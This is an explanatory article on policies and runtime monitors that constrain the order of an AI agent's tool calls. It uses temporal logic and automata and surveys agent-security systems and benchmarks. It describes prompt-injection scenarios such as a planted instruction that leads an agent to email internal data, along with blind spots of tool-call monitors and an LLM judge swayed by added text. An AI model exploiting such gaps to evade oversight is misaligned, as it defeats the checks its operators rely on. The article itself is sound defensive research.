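# Declarative and imperative specification of permitted tool-call sequences for AI agents

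## Tool-call sequences and the two ways to limit them

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions outside the model that search an inbox, query a database, move money or delete a file. The model outputs a request, ordinary software runs the function, and the result comes back to the model as text. Many safeguards inspect these requests one at a time, but some harm depends on their order. For example, a refund is proper after an approval and improper without one, although the request to the payment system may be identical in both cases. To control order, an engineer needs a policy over whole sequences of requests. The policy can either list forbidden and required orderings and allow everything else, or describe the permitted sequences and refuse everything else.

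### The agent loop, the trace and the monitor

A control program called the harness runs the agent in a loop. At each step, as Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Sapien* (2026), the harness gives the model its current context, which includes the user's request and the history of calls and results, and the model outputs either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write the loop as a pair of equations:

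c_i = A(o_{i−1})  and  o_i = E(c_i)

A is the agent, E is the environment in which the tools run, c_i is the call at step i, and o_i is its result. The user's request is o_0. If a call fails, the error message goes into o_i and the model reads it at the next step. The loop stops when the model signals completion or when the loop reaches a fixed limit on steps. That limit may allow many steps. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, mentions that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

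A tool call has a name and arguments, for example send_email(to=..., body=...). The trace is the finite, ordered record of an agent's tool calls and their results in one run. Some researchers also include the messages between user and agent, as in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026). Neither definition includes the model's internal reasoning, which is convenient because a policy on the order of calls can be checked from what the model has already done, without working out why it proposed a call.

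A monitor is a program that sits between the model and the tools and allows or refuses each proposed call according to a policy. Operating systems have long used "reference monitors" to check the actions of programs that nobody fully trusts, and in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. A monitor for agents appends the proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether the longer trace still complies with the policy; *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes its check in these terms. If the longer trace does not comply, the call does not run, and the model usually receives the reason so that it can try something else.

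This arrangement works only if every tool call passes through the monitor and the trace contains everything that matters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIGIL* that their monitor cannot judge computation inside an opaque script, because that computation never appears as a tool call. A tool that runs arbitrary Python code poses a similar problem, since the trace shows one call whatever the code does. A monitor of tool calls also cannot stop a harmful sentence in the agent's final answer, because no call is involved.

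### A harmless call after the wrong calls

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three calls. A user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary. The agent reads the document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an external address. It then reads a sensitive internal file and proposes an email to that address. The agent is meant to read files and send email, and an email to the same recipient would be harmless if its contents came only from public material. This one is dangerous because it follows the two reads and draws on both. An engineer could stop the attack by forbidding all external emails, regardless of earlier calls, but that would also block legitimate ones.

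A sequence can be wrong because it omits a required call. In an example that Li and colleagues base on a recorded run, an agent processing video from a moving car estimated the camera's motion and passed the estimate directly to a program that marks moving objects. It skipped a validation step that the written instructions required, but each call was valid and the final output passed its format checks. Attackers can also build harmful sequences deliberately. Kekatos and colleagues cite STAC, a collection of attacks assembled from individually benign calls, with a reported success rate above 90%.

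### A policy as a set of traces

If Σ is the set of all tool calls an agent could make and Σ* is the set of all finite sequences of them, then a policy on order is a set P ⊆ Σ* of permitted traces. Results matter too, but the order of calls is enough to explain the principle. Tiffany and colleagues describe the ideal policy as one that admits every appropriate way of doing the user's task and denies all others. If P is too large, it contains harmful traces; if it is too small, the monitor produces false blocks, refusing calls that the task legitimately needed. Tiffany and colleagues doubt that any policy language can reach the ideal in general, since whether a call is appropriate may depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

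A monitor has to decide whether to allow a call during the run, when it has only the beginning of a trace. Under Sapien's rule, a call may run if the trace with that call added is the beginning of at least one sequence in P. This test makes sense however the engineer wrote the policy.

A declarative policy starts with every trace in Σ*, and each rule can only remove the traces that break it. With no rules, every trace is permitted, as *Inter-Paradigm Translation of Process Models using Simulation and Mining* (2016) notes of declarative process models. An imperative policy starts with no permitted traces, and each path the author describes can only add to them. With no paths, the agent can do nothing. Omitting a rule therefore leaves a harmful sequence permitted, whereas omitting a path blocks a useful one.

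### Where the words come from

The contrast comes from business-process modelling, the design of software that steers office work such as orders, claims and patient files. In 2006, Pesic and van der Aalst's *A Declarative Approach for Flexible Business Processes Management* criticized the usual modelling languages as "imperative" because they prescribed each step, forced designers to specify more than the business required, and so needed frequent changes. In one of the paper's examples, a customer buys a book. The conventional model, drawn as a Petri net (a diagram in which tokens move between steps), lets the customer pay only after both the book and the bill have arrived. The declarative model requires only that the bill come before the payment, so it also lets the customer pay before the book arrives, which nobody had a reason to forbid.

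*Declarative workflows* (van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg, 2009) says that in a declarative workflow "anything is possible as long as it is not explicitly forbidden." *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) calls this approach "open" and the imperative one "closed", because an imperative model implicitly forbids every trace outside the flows it represents. A declarative model therefore permits sequences its author never considered unless a rule excludes them, while an imperative model forbids them. Pesic and van der Aalst observe that a designer can still add enough rules to a declarative model to make it behave exactly like an imperative one.

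The process modellers favoured the open default because they wanted to give employees room to work. That reason does not fully apply to an agent that a planted instruction can hijack. Process modellers also disagreed among themselves. In 2009, Fahland, Luebke and colleagues remarked in *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages* that people argued heatedly over the merits of modelling languages with little evidence. For a firmer basis, they turned to research on how programmers understand code.

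Software engineers also use "declarative" more loosely, for any rule kept outside program code. Kekatos and colleagues use the word for formulas in a temporal logic, in contrast to safety rules that each development team rewrites in its own code. Microsoft's announcement of the Agent Control Specification, a format for attaching policies to agents, includes an endorsement from the agent framework CrewAI calling for "declarative, portable" guardrails. In this sense, the word describes where a rule is kept and how people can read it, but not whether calls are allowed or denied by default. Palumbo and colleagues write policies in Datalog, a declarative language first developed for querying databases. Their rules can derive that a call is allowed or that it is denied, and a denial overrides an allowance. If the rules derive neither, the monitor uses the default the operator has chosen, so the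 same language can express both kinds of policy.

A regular expression, a compact notation for patterns of symbols, is declarative in the looser sense when an engineer stores it in a configuration file to specify the permitted call sequences. It is still imperative in the sense taken from process modelling, because the monitor refuses any call sequence that the pattern does not match.

### The refund agent

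A small customer-service agent makes the difference concrete. It has five tools, each with a letter for short:

| Letter | Tool | What the call does |
|---|---|---|
| L | lookup | finds the customer's order |
| A | approve | obtains approval for a refund |
| R | refund | sends the money |
| E | email | writes to the customer |
| C | close | closes the case |

The declarative policy for this agent has two rules. The approval rule is that no refund may come before an approval. The email rule is that an email must eventually follow every refund. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) can express both exactly. The imperative policy describes one route: one or more lookups, then approve, refund and email in that order, with no other calls in between or afterwards.

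Both policies permit the run L, A, R, E, and both stop an agent that looks up an order and goes straight to the refund. The declarative policy rejects L, R because it already breaks the approval rule, and no later call can repair that. The imperative policy rejects it because only another lookup or an approval may follow L.

Suppose the agent has finished L, A, R, E and tries to close the case (C). Neither policy mentions C, so the declarative policy allows it at any point in the run, even before the first lookup, while the imperative policy never allows it. The declarative policy also has no rule about L, so the agent may approve and refund without looking up the order, whereas the imperative policy requires at least one lookup. Every complete run that follows the imperative route also satisfies both declarative rules, but many runs that satisfy the rules don't follow the route.

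Neither policy can make an agent finish the sequence. If the agent stops after L, A, R, the customer never gets the email, so the finished trace belongs to neither permitted set. Yet each call was acceptable when the agent made it, and after the refund there was no further call for the monitor to refuse. Tiffany and colleagues describe the same limit in their own monitor, which prevents unauthorised calls but cannot make an agent carry on working.

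### Why limits on single calls are not enough

The simplest restriction on an agent is a tool allowlist, a list of tools that it may call in any order and with any arguments. If K is the set of calls that the list allows, the permitted traces are K*, all finite sequences of calls from K. Reordering a permitted trace or removing calls from it always gives another permitted trace. An allowlist therefore can't enforce the refund agent's approval rule, because any list that permits the trace L, A, R, E must allow R, so it also permits R alone.

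Checks on arguments make K smaller without changing this. An engineer might allow refunds only up to 100 dollars, but an unapproved refund of 80 dollars would still go through. Tiffany and colleagues give a related case in which a user asks an agent to refund "the person who sent me money last week". The smallest allowlist that works for this task contains the tools for listing transactions and sending money, so it permits a payment of any amount to any account. A fixed check on the arguments cannot limit the payment to the right recipient and amount, because these are unknown until the agent has read the transactions.

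Progent is a well-developed system of this kind. Each of its rules names a tool, states conditions on the arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that meet them. One rule in Shi and colleagues' main example allows a Slack message only when the recipient is alice. The monitor applies forbidding rules before allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. An imperative policy has the same default, but Progent's rules list individual calls. Each decision depends only on the proposed call and the current rules.

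Earlier calls can still affect which calls are allowed, because a language model may rewrite the rules after a tool returns its result. In the same example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email, and the initial policy allows only the search for that email. Once the agent has read the list, the language model proposes rules that also allow reading other emails and posting to Slack. A solver for logical formulas then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval. In effect, the search comes before the Slack message, but no written rule requires this order. It depends on what the language model proposes at each step and on who approves the change.

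This is enough to stop many attacks. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The agent was GPT-4o, and every expansion of the policy was approved automatically. When the initial policy was never updated, the rate was 2.5%. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

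Single-call limits do worse when an attack uses the same tools as the task. Tiffany and colleagues tested allowlists by a stricter standard, counting an attack as prevented only if the policy left no way for a fully hijacked agent to carry it out. Across four models, allowlists prevented 82.7% to 86.8% of attacks on AgentDojo. On 20 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they prevented only 22.5% to 35.0%, compared with 62.5% to 85.0% for Sapien's sequence policies. Order doesn't account for all of that difference, since Sapien also checks each call's arguments against the results of earlier calls.

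## Writing forbidden and required orderings in temporal logic

Engineers can write rules such as "no refund before an approval" in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to propositional logic. Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 to reason about programs, and its formulas describe infinite traces. An agent's run ends, so rules for agents need the finite-trace version, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced in 2013. The two logics share a syntax, but some formulas change meaning when the trace has a last position, so translating a rule carelessly from LTL to LTLf can allow an unapproved refund.

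### Syntax and meaning

An LTLf formula is true or false at a position in a trace. The simplest formula is a single letter, such as R, which is true at position i if call i is a refund. Longer formulas are built from simpler ones using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if ... then" (→) and the temporal operators below. The definitions follow *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024), except that positions here start at 1. Process modellers usually assume that exactly one event happens at each position, which suits an agent that makes one call at a time.

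| Formula | Name | True at position i of a trace with n calls when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | i < n and φ is true at i + 1 |
| Xw φ | weak next | i = n, or φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some position j from i to n, and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some position from i to n |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every position from i to n |
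| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true at i, or G φ is true at i |

Only the temporal operators X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates true U φ, G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, and Xw φ abbreviates ¬X ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1.

For example, we can check the refund agent's email rule, G(R → F E), against the four-call trace A, R, E, R. In this trace, the agent gets an approval, sends a refund, emails the customer and then sends another refund.

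| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | A | R | E | R |
| R | false | true | false | true |
| F E | true | true | true | false |
| R → F E | true | true | true | false |
| G(R → F E) | false | false | false | false |

F E is true up to and including the email at position 3, and false at position 4. R → F E is false only where there is a refund and F E is false, which is also position 4. G(R → F E) is true at a position only if R → F E is true there and at every later position, so the failure at position 4 makes it false at every position, including position 1. The trace therefore violates the rule, because the email at position 3 follows the earlier refund but no email follows the refund at position 4.

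### The DECLARE templates

Few people write temporal formulas from scratch. DECLARE, the process language that came out of Pesic and van der Aalst's work, offers templates with blanks for the names of events. According to Chiariello and colleagues, the templates go back to patterns that researchers had collected in system verification. A fixed set makes rules easier to write and lets programmers build faster checkers for it. Here are six of the templates, filled in for the refund agent:

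| Template | Formula | Plain reading | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence(L) | F L | There is at least one lookup | A, L | A, R, E |
| Absence(R) | ¬F R | There is no refund | L, E | L, A, R |
| Precedence(A, R) | ¬R W A | No refund comes before the first approval | L, A, R | L, R, A |
| Response(R, E) | G(R → F E) | An email comes at some point after every refund | R, L, E | E, R |
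| Succession(R, E) | G(R → F E) ∧ (¬E W R) | An email comes after every refund, and none comes before the first refund | A, R, E | E, R, E |
| Not-succession(C, R) | G(C → ¬F R) | No refund comes after the case is closed | R, C | C, L, R |

Some templates do not restrict the order of events. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* uses the example of a customer booking a place at an event. The "responded existence" constraint F pay → F accept requires a customer who pays to also accept the booking company's regulations, before or after paying. A "not co-existence" constraint forbids a customer from both collecting a ticket and canceling, in either order.

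Other templates are stricter versions of response and precedence. Alternate response requires an email after each refund before the next refund, so the trace R, R, E satisfies plain response but not alternate response. Chain response requires the email to be the next call, so R, L, E satisfies alternate response but not chain response. Each stricter template removes some of the freedom that the declarative form normally leaves, and an author who uses chain templates throughout is close to writing out a fixed sequence of calls.

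### The refund policy as one formula

The refund agent's declarative policy joins a precedence rule and a response rule:

(¬R W A) ∧ G(R → F E)

The formula allows L, A, R, E, as intended. It also allows A, R, R, E, in which one approval and one email cover two refunds, because the precedence rule restricts refunds only until the first approval. A company that wants an approval for each refund needs the alternate version of precedence. Neither version checks whether the approval and the refund are for the same order, because the letters carry no data.

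Both ¬R W A and ¬R U A forbid refunds before an approval, but ¬R U A also requires an approval to happen at some point. If the customer only asks where a parcel is, the agent looks up the order, replies and stops, giving the trace L, E, which satisfies ¬R W A but violates ¬R U A.

### Formulas that differ from their plain reading

Precedence and response are easy to confuse, because "approval, then refund" could describe either. Response(A, R), or G(A → F R), requires the agent to send a refund after every approval. It does not forbid refunds without approval, so a trace containing only R satisfies it because no approval triggers the rule.

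The same effect makes every response rule true in a trace without its trigger, and logicians say that such a rule holds vacuously. An agent that never sends a refund complies with the email rule, and so does an agent that makes no calls. This matters when someone uses compliance as evidence. Chiariello and colleagues define a rule's support as the share of recorded traces that satisfy it, and note that analysts usually treat high support as a sign of relevance. If a log contains no refunds, the email rule has 100% support, although the log contains no information about what the agent does after a refund.

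Combining "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) has different effects on infinite and finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F E means that emails never stop coming, and F G E means that from some point on every call is an email. On a finite trace with at least one call, both mean only that the last call is an email. G F E requires F E to be true at the last position, which happens only if the last call is an email, and F E is then true at every earlier position as well. F G E requires a stretch of emails that continues to the end of the trace, but a stretch of one is enough. An engineer who wrote G F E to keep customers informed would therefore reject L, A, R, E, C and accept a trace with a single email at the end. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses this finite-trace meaning by defining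 the template End(x), "the last event is x", as G F x.

The operator F ("eventually") covers the current position as well as later ones. If R means that a refund occurs, G(R → ¬F R) therefore forbids all refunds rather than only repeat refunds, because a refund at the current position already makes F R true. To allow at most one refund, Barbaro and colleagues write G(R → ¬X F R), in which X starts the search at the next position.

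The last position also separates next from weak next. G(R → X E) fails on L, A, R because there is no next call, whereas G(R → Xw E) holds. In infinite LTL there is always a next position and the two operators coincide, so formulas written for infinite traces can go wrong here. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) has an LTL formula for alternate precedence that, with the refund agent's letters, becomes

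(¬R W A) ∧ G(R → X(¬R W A))

Under the finite-trace rules, this formula rejects the sequence A, R (a properly approved refund) because X is false at the last position. Chiariello and colleagues avoid this by using weak next in place of X.

A more dangerous error can occur at the first position in a trace. Chain precedence is meant to require an approval immediately before every refund, and *Time to Reason* (2026) formalises it in LTLf as G(X R → A). At each position, this formula checks only the next call, so it never checks the first one, and a trace that opens with an unapproved refund can satisfy it. Chiariello and colleagues add ¬R as a separate condition at the first position. Without that condition, a monitor would allow a refund as the agent's first call.

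### Rules about the past

All the formulas so far look forward from the start of the trace, whereas a monitor deciding on a call knows only the past. Some versions of the logic have operators that look back:

- Y φ ("yesterday") is true if there is a previous position and φ is true there.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ is true now or was true at some earlier position, and φ has been true at every position after that one, up to and including the current one.
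- O φ ("once") abbreviates true S φ, so it means that φ is true now or was true earlier.

With these, the approval rule becomes G(R → O A), meaning that whenever a refund occurs, an approval has occurred. It permits the same traces as ¬R W A, since no call is both an approval and a refund. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) uses this form of precedence and adds conditions on data and time. The form is convenient for checking a call before it runs, because the left side of the arrow identifies the call to check and the right side depends only on calls already in the record. The monitor only needs to store whether an approval has occurred.

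The stricter rule, which requires a new approval for each refund, is also short in this style. It is G(R → Y(¬R S A)) in the notation of Barbaro and colleagues. In the sequence A, R, R, the second refund violates the rule because another refund has occurred since the approval. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* discusses a similar pair of rules about a person who needs permission to enter a restricted area. According to the paper, "permission before entry" is easy to write in LTLf with only future operators, but "new permission for each entry" is not so easy, and the paper writes the latter in a richer logic that includes regular expressions.

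A monitor cannot check any equivalent of the email rule at the time of the refund, because the email comes later. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that the Datalog policies of Palumbo and colleagues can require a past condition but not a follow-up action. An engineer can sometimes get around this limit by attaching the requirement to a later call. For the refund agent, the rule G(C → ¬(¬E S R)) forbids closing the case before the email for a refund has been sent, and a monitor can enforce it when the agent tries to close the case. This rule is weaker than the original, because an agent that stops without closing the case is never checked.

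### Temporal expressions for three cooperating agents

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) adapts to agents the style of temporal assertions that chip designers have long used to check simulated hardware. Its Python package, Oroboro, evaluates expressions at each tool call. The expression `a + b` matches if `a` holds at the current event and `b` holds at the next. The expression `a >> b` means that if `a` holds at the current event, `b` must match starting from the next.

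The paper applies the package to a demonstration from Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. A Weather agent answers questions about the weather and passes greetings and farewells to two helper agents. Handing over control is itself a tool call, so it appears in the trace. One of the three rules is

transfer to Greeting >> say_hello + transfer to Weather

If g, h and w stand for these three calls, the rule in LTLf is G(g → X(h ∧ X w)). The farewell rule has the same form. The remaining rule requires a weather lookup or another transfer immediately after a transfer back to the Weather agent.

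The paper also draws the whole system as a five-state diagram and notes that a program could check every run against it. It uses temporal expressions instead because, it argues, a complete state machine is often an over-specification. The difference is small in this example because the three rules fix what comes after every transfer. But they don't specify what comes after a weather lookup, so they would accept a call to say_hello then, without a transfer to the Greeting agent.

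The test used one short script, in which a user asks for a greeting and then for the weather in New York. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, ten runs produced no violations. With a small Llama 3.2 model in the two helper agents, three of ten runs failed. In the failure the paper shows, the Greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself instead of to the Weather agent, and the package reported both the missing transfer and the missing second greeting. The experiment is small, and the script never asks for a farewell, so the farewell rule is vacuously true and untested in runs that follow the script.

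Oroboro's operators include repetition between a minimum and a maximum number of times, but the paper describes no unlimited "eventually", so the refund agent's email rule would need a deadline, such as an email within five calls. The deadline makes the rule stricter, but it also makes a violation detectable during the run if the agent makes enough calls to reach the limit.

### Contracts for agents

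Xiao and colleagues use LTLf directly in their system ContrAgent, which can block calls during a run or grade recorded runs. Each rule is a contract with two formulas. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do in that case. Instead of single letters, the formulas use tests, and several tests can be true of one call. For example, Call(refund) is true when the agent calls the refund tool, and Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 is true when the refund is at most 42.

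A language model drafts the formulas from written policies by filling templates, and the system translates each one back into English for a person to review. Among the paper's examples, "refund only after a policy check" is

(¬Call(r) U Call(c)) ∨ G ¬Call(r)

where r is the refund and c the check. This is weak until written out in full. Another example in the paper requires an approval to occur, forbids refunds before it and sets the 42-dollar limit. Under that contract, a session in which the customer never wanted a refund would end in a violation.

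One of the published formulas does not match its description. The rule requires a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. Xiao and colleagues formalise it as (¬Call(s) U Call(k)) ∨ G ¬Call(s), where s is the sending and k is the confirmation. This formula omits the reading of untrusted content, so it would hold even if an agent obtained a confirmation, then read a malicious page, then sent something. It would also fail for an agent that sent something without confirmation but had read nothing untrusted. With u for the untrusted read, G(Call(u) → (¬Call(s) W Call(k))) would fit the description. Xiao and colleagues tested each example rule on one minimal violating trace and one compliant trace, which were too few to expose the difference.

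For a response rule, ContrAgent keeps the duty open during the session. If the duty is still open when the agent finishes, ContrAgent sends the agent a message requesting the missing action and records a violation if the agent does not comply. A rule with "next" instead of "eventually" allows firmer control because the monitor can refuse every call except the required one, although the agent can still stop without making that call.

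The main live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each of seven domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Condition | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
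| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success with ContrAgent dropped to 68% because blocking bad calls doesn't help a weak agent choose the right ones.

It is less clear how much of this is due to rules on order. When Xiao and colleagues replayed SOPBench runs recorded from 23 models, violations of rules on values and thresholds made up 74% to 100% of what the contracts caught, depending on the model. The contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs overall, and 54.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used for the 98% result in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed runs to gaps in what the contracts cover. The contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the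 23 models.

In a replay of recorded runs from 22 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, the contracts cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. They blocked calls whose target came from a tool's output and was not among the task's legitimate targets. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have. Contracts learned from the attacks cut the rate to 1.7%, but they were tested on the same attacks. Most of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call.

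When also used to grade finished runs, the contracts reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 91.8% on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. GPT-4o as judge scored 74.4%. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which it also followed every rule in all four attempts. This was mostly because the policies forbid writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, and nearly all of Claude's successful runs broke that rule. Without the rule, Claude did both in all four attempts on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains. Another model, o4-mini, made an ordering error in 46% of its otherwise successful telecom runs by acting before it looked up the customer's data usage.

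### Temporal logic as a test of finished runs

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic only for evaluation, in a framework called RAS-Eval. Its language has future and past operators, and the basic tests in a formula can refer to a call's arguments, a tool's result or the state of the computer, such as whether a file exists. The existing verification program nuXmv checks the formulas.

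nuXmv works with infinite traces, so Fu and colleagues add a starting position before the first event and a final position that repeats forever, at which no calls happen. This changes some of the results above. G F E is now false for every run, because no emails occur in the endless final stretch. The short formula for chain precedence, on the other hand, now catches a refund on the first call, because there is a position before it from which to look ahead. The meaning of "next" shifts too. RAS-Eval gives a call and its result separate positions, so the position after a refund normally holds the refund's result. In ContrAgent the result belongs to the same position as the call, and "next" means the agent's next action. Anyone moving a formula from one system to the other would have to check every X in it.

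Such formulas are useful for evaluation because they give the same answer each time. Fu and colleagues compared them with a language model as judge, and altered the text of each run without changing what the agent had done, such as by adding a sentence saying that all had gone well. At least one such change reversed the judge's security verdict in 25.4% of runs, and in 40.9% when the judge was itself an agent with tools. The formulas' verdicts never changed, because they depend only on events and the computer's state.

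In another experiment, Fu and colleagues measured how much a record of tool calls leaves out by removing every test of the computer's state and keeping only tool-call events. The formulas detected successful attacks in 93.8% of the attack runs with full observation of the computer, but in 47.0% with tool-call events alone. For malicious code hidden inside a tool, detection fell from 100% to zero.

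An AI agent wrote 956 formulas to define successful completion of 200 tasks. People then spot-checked them and revised 128, mostly because they were too strict. Fu and colleagues found a similar fault when they compared generated formulas with AgentDojo's own checks. Some formulas allowed only one way of doing the task and rejected other acceptable ways, which is a characteristic fault of imperative policies, even though the formulas were declarative in form.

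## Checking ordering rules before each call runs

When the refund agent proposes a refund, the email that must follow has not been sent yet. The monitor therefore has to check whether the calls so far satisfy the rules and, if not, whether later calls still could. The usual method is to translate the rules into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state for each call. The current state records everything about past calls that the rules depend on, so the monitor never has to reread the trace.

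### The automaton for the refund policy

The automaton for the refund policy, (¬R W A) ∧ G(R → F E), has four states. A state is "accepting" if a trace that ends there satisfies the policy.

| State | Situation | What the remaining calls must satisfy | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | No approval yet | (¬R W A) ∧ G(R → F E) | Yes |
| q1 | Approved, no email owed | G(R → F E) | Yes |
| q2 | Approved, email owed | F E ∧ G(R → F E) | No |
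| q3 | Dead: a refund came before any approval | No continuation is good enough | No |

The third column shows why four states are enough. At the start, the whole formula must still be satisfied. An approval permanently satisfies the approval rule, leaving only the email rule. A refund then adds the requirement F E, and an email removes it. Traces that leave the same requirement share a state, so the trace A, R and the trace L, A, R, R both lead to q2, where one email satisfies the remaining requirement.

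The transition table gives the next state for each call:

| Current state | L | A | R | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0 | q1 | q3 | q0 | q0 |
| q1 | q1 | q1 | q2 | q1 | q1 |
| q2 | q2 | q2 | q2 | q1 | q2 |
| q3 | q3 | q3 | q3 | q3 | q3 |

For the trace L, A, R, E, the automaton starts in q0. The lookup leaves it in q0, the approval moves it to q1, the refund moves it to q2, and the email returns it to q1, which is an accepting state.

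A trace that starts with R goes to q3. Every entry in the q3 row is q3, so a later approval does not change the state. A monitor that checks each call before it runs finds q3 in the table and refuses the refund. Because the refund did not run, it does not enter the trace, and the monitor stays in q0. The agent can then obtain an approval and propose the refund again.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished trace

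*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* defines four verdicts for a trace that may still continue:

- Satisfied for now: the trace satisfies the policy, but some continuation would violate it.
- Violated for now: the trace does not satisfy the policy, but some continuation would.
- Satisfied for good: the trace satisfies the policy, and so does every continuation.
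- Violated for good: neither the trace nor any continuation satisfies the policy.

A program can assign one of these verdicts to each state of the automaton before the agent runs. An accepting state is satisfied for good if no path leads from it to a non-accepting state, and otherwise satisfied for now. A non-accepting state is violated for good if no path leads from it to an accepting state, and otherwise violated for now. In the refund policy, q0 and q1 are satisfied for now, q2 is violated for now and q3 is violated for good.

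The refund policy is never permanently satisfied, because the agent can always send another refund, which requires another email. The approval rule on its own is permanently satisfied after the first approval, so a monitor could stop checking it at that point.

The monitor refuses a call only if the next state would be "violated for good". If it also refused calls that lead to "violated for now", it would refuse every refund, since an approved refund always leads to q2. But if the run ends in q2, the agent has violated the policy.

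### Compiling the rules or evaluating them at each call

With an automaton, each check takes one table lookup, but building the automaton can take a lot of computation. The construction in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* first produces a nondeterministic automaton, in which the same call may lead to several possible next states. For a formula with n subformulas, this automaton can have up to 2^n states. Making it deterministic, so that each call leads to only one next state, can require a state for every set of those states, or up to 2^(2^n) states. With five subformulas, the bounds are 32 and about 4.3 billion states.

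These bounds are usually far too pessimistic. The paper notes that the minimised deterministic automaton is often about the same size as the nondeterministic one or smaller. The refund formula has nine subformulas, but its automaton has only four states.

A long list of small rules can also produce a large automaton. The approval rule needs three states (waiting, approved and dead), and the email rule needs two (owed and not owed). That makes six combinations, but the refund policy uses only four, because an agent waiting for approval cannot owe an email and the two dead combinations behave identically. Ten rules with three states each could have up to 59,049 combinations, although many may be unreachable or equivalent.

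A monitor can avoid this overhead by evaluating the formula on the trace at every call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does this with a language that extends temporal logic on finite traces with variables for values such as file names. Its evaluator follows the structure of the formula, checking every position for "always" and searching forward for "eventually". Evaluating the email rule on a trace of 300 calls takes at most about 45,000 short steps, which is little work for a computer.

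However, direct evaluation shows only whether the trace so far satisfies a rule. After L, A, R, the email rule is false, so a monitor relying on this result would refuse the refund, even though the email could still follow. Elkoussy and Perez therefore enforce a rule during the run only if it has a "bad prefix", a beginning that violates the rule however the run continues. The single call R is a bad prefix for the approval rule. The email rule has no bad prefix, so their system checks it when the run ends. A monitor can enforce a rule with a deadline, such as an email within five calls, once the deadline passes.

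Sorting the rules this way works only if they are separate. The complete refund formula has a bad prefix because of the approval rule, but it is also false after L, A, R, although a later email can still make it true. A monitor that directly evaluated the complete formula would again refuse every refund.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, which checks the possible continuations without building an automaton. Its rules consist of predicates such as Before and After. If the tools take an order number, the refund policy could be written as

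Before(refund(order = x), True, approve(order = y), x == y)

After(refund(order = x), True, email(order = y), x == y)

The first tool in each rule is the trigger. When the agent sends a refund, the Before rule requires an earlier approval for the same order, and the After rule requires a later email. "True" means the rule applies to all refunds.

For each proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including the proposal, into first-order logic. It leaves later events unspecified, except that the trace must eventually end. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then tries to complete the trace so that every rule holds. If it succeeds, the call may run. If it fails or doesn't finish within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call, so a timeout can block a call that follows the rules but cannot let a violation through.

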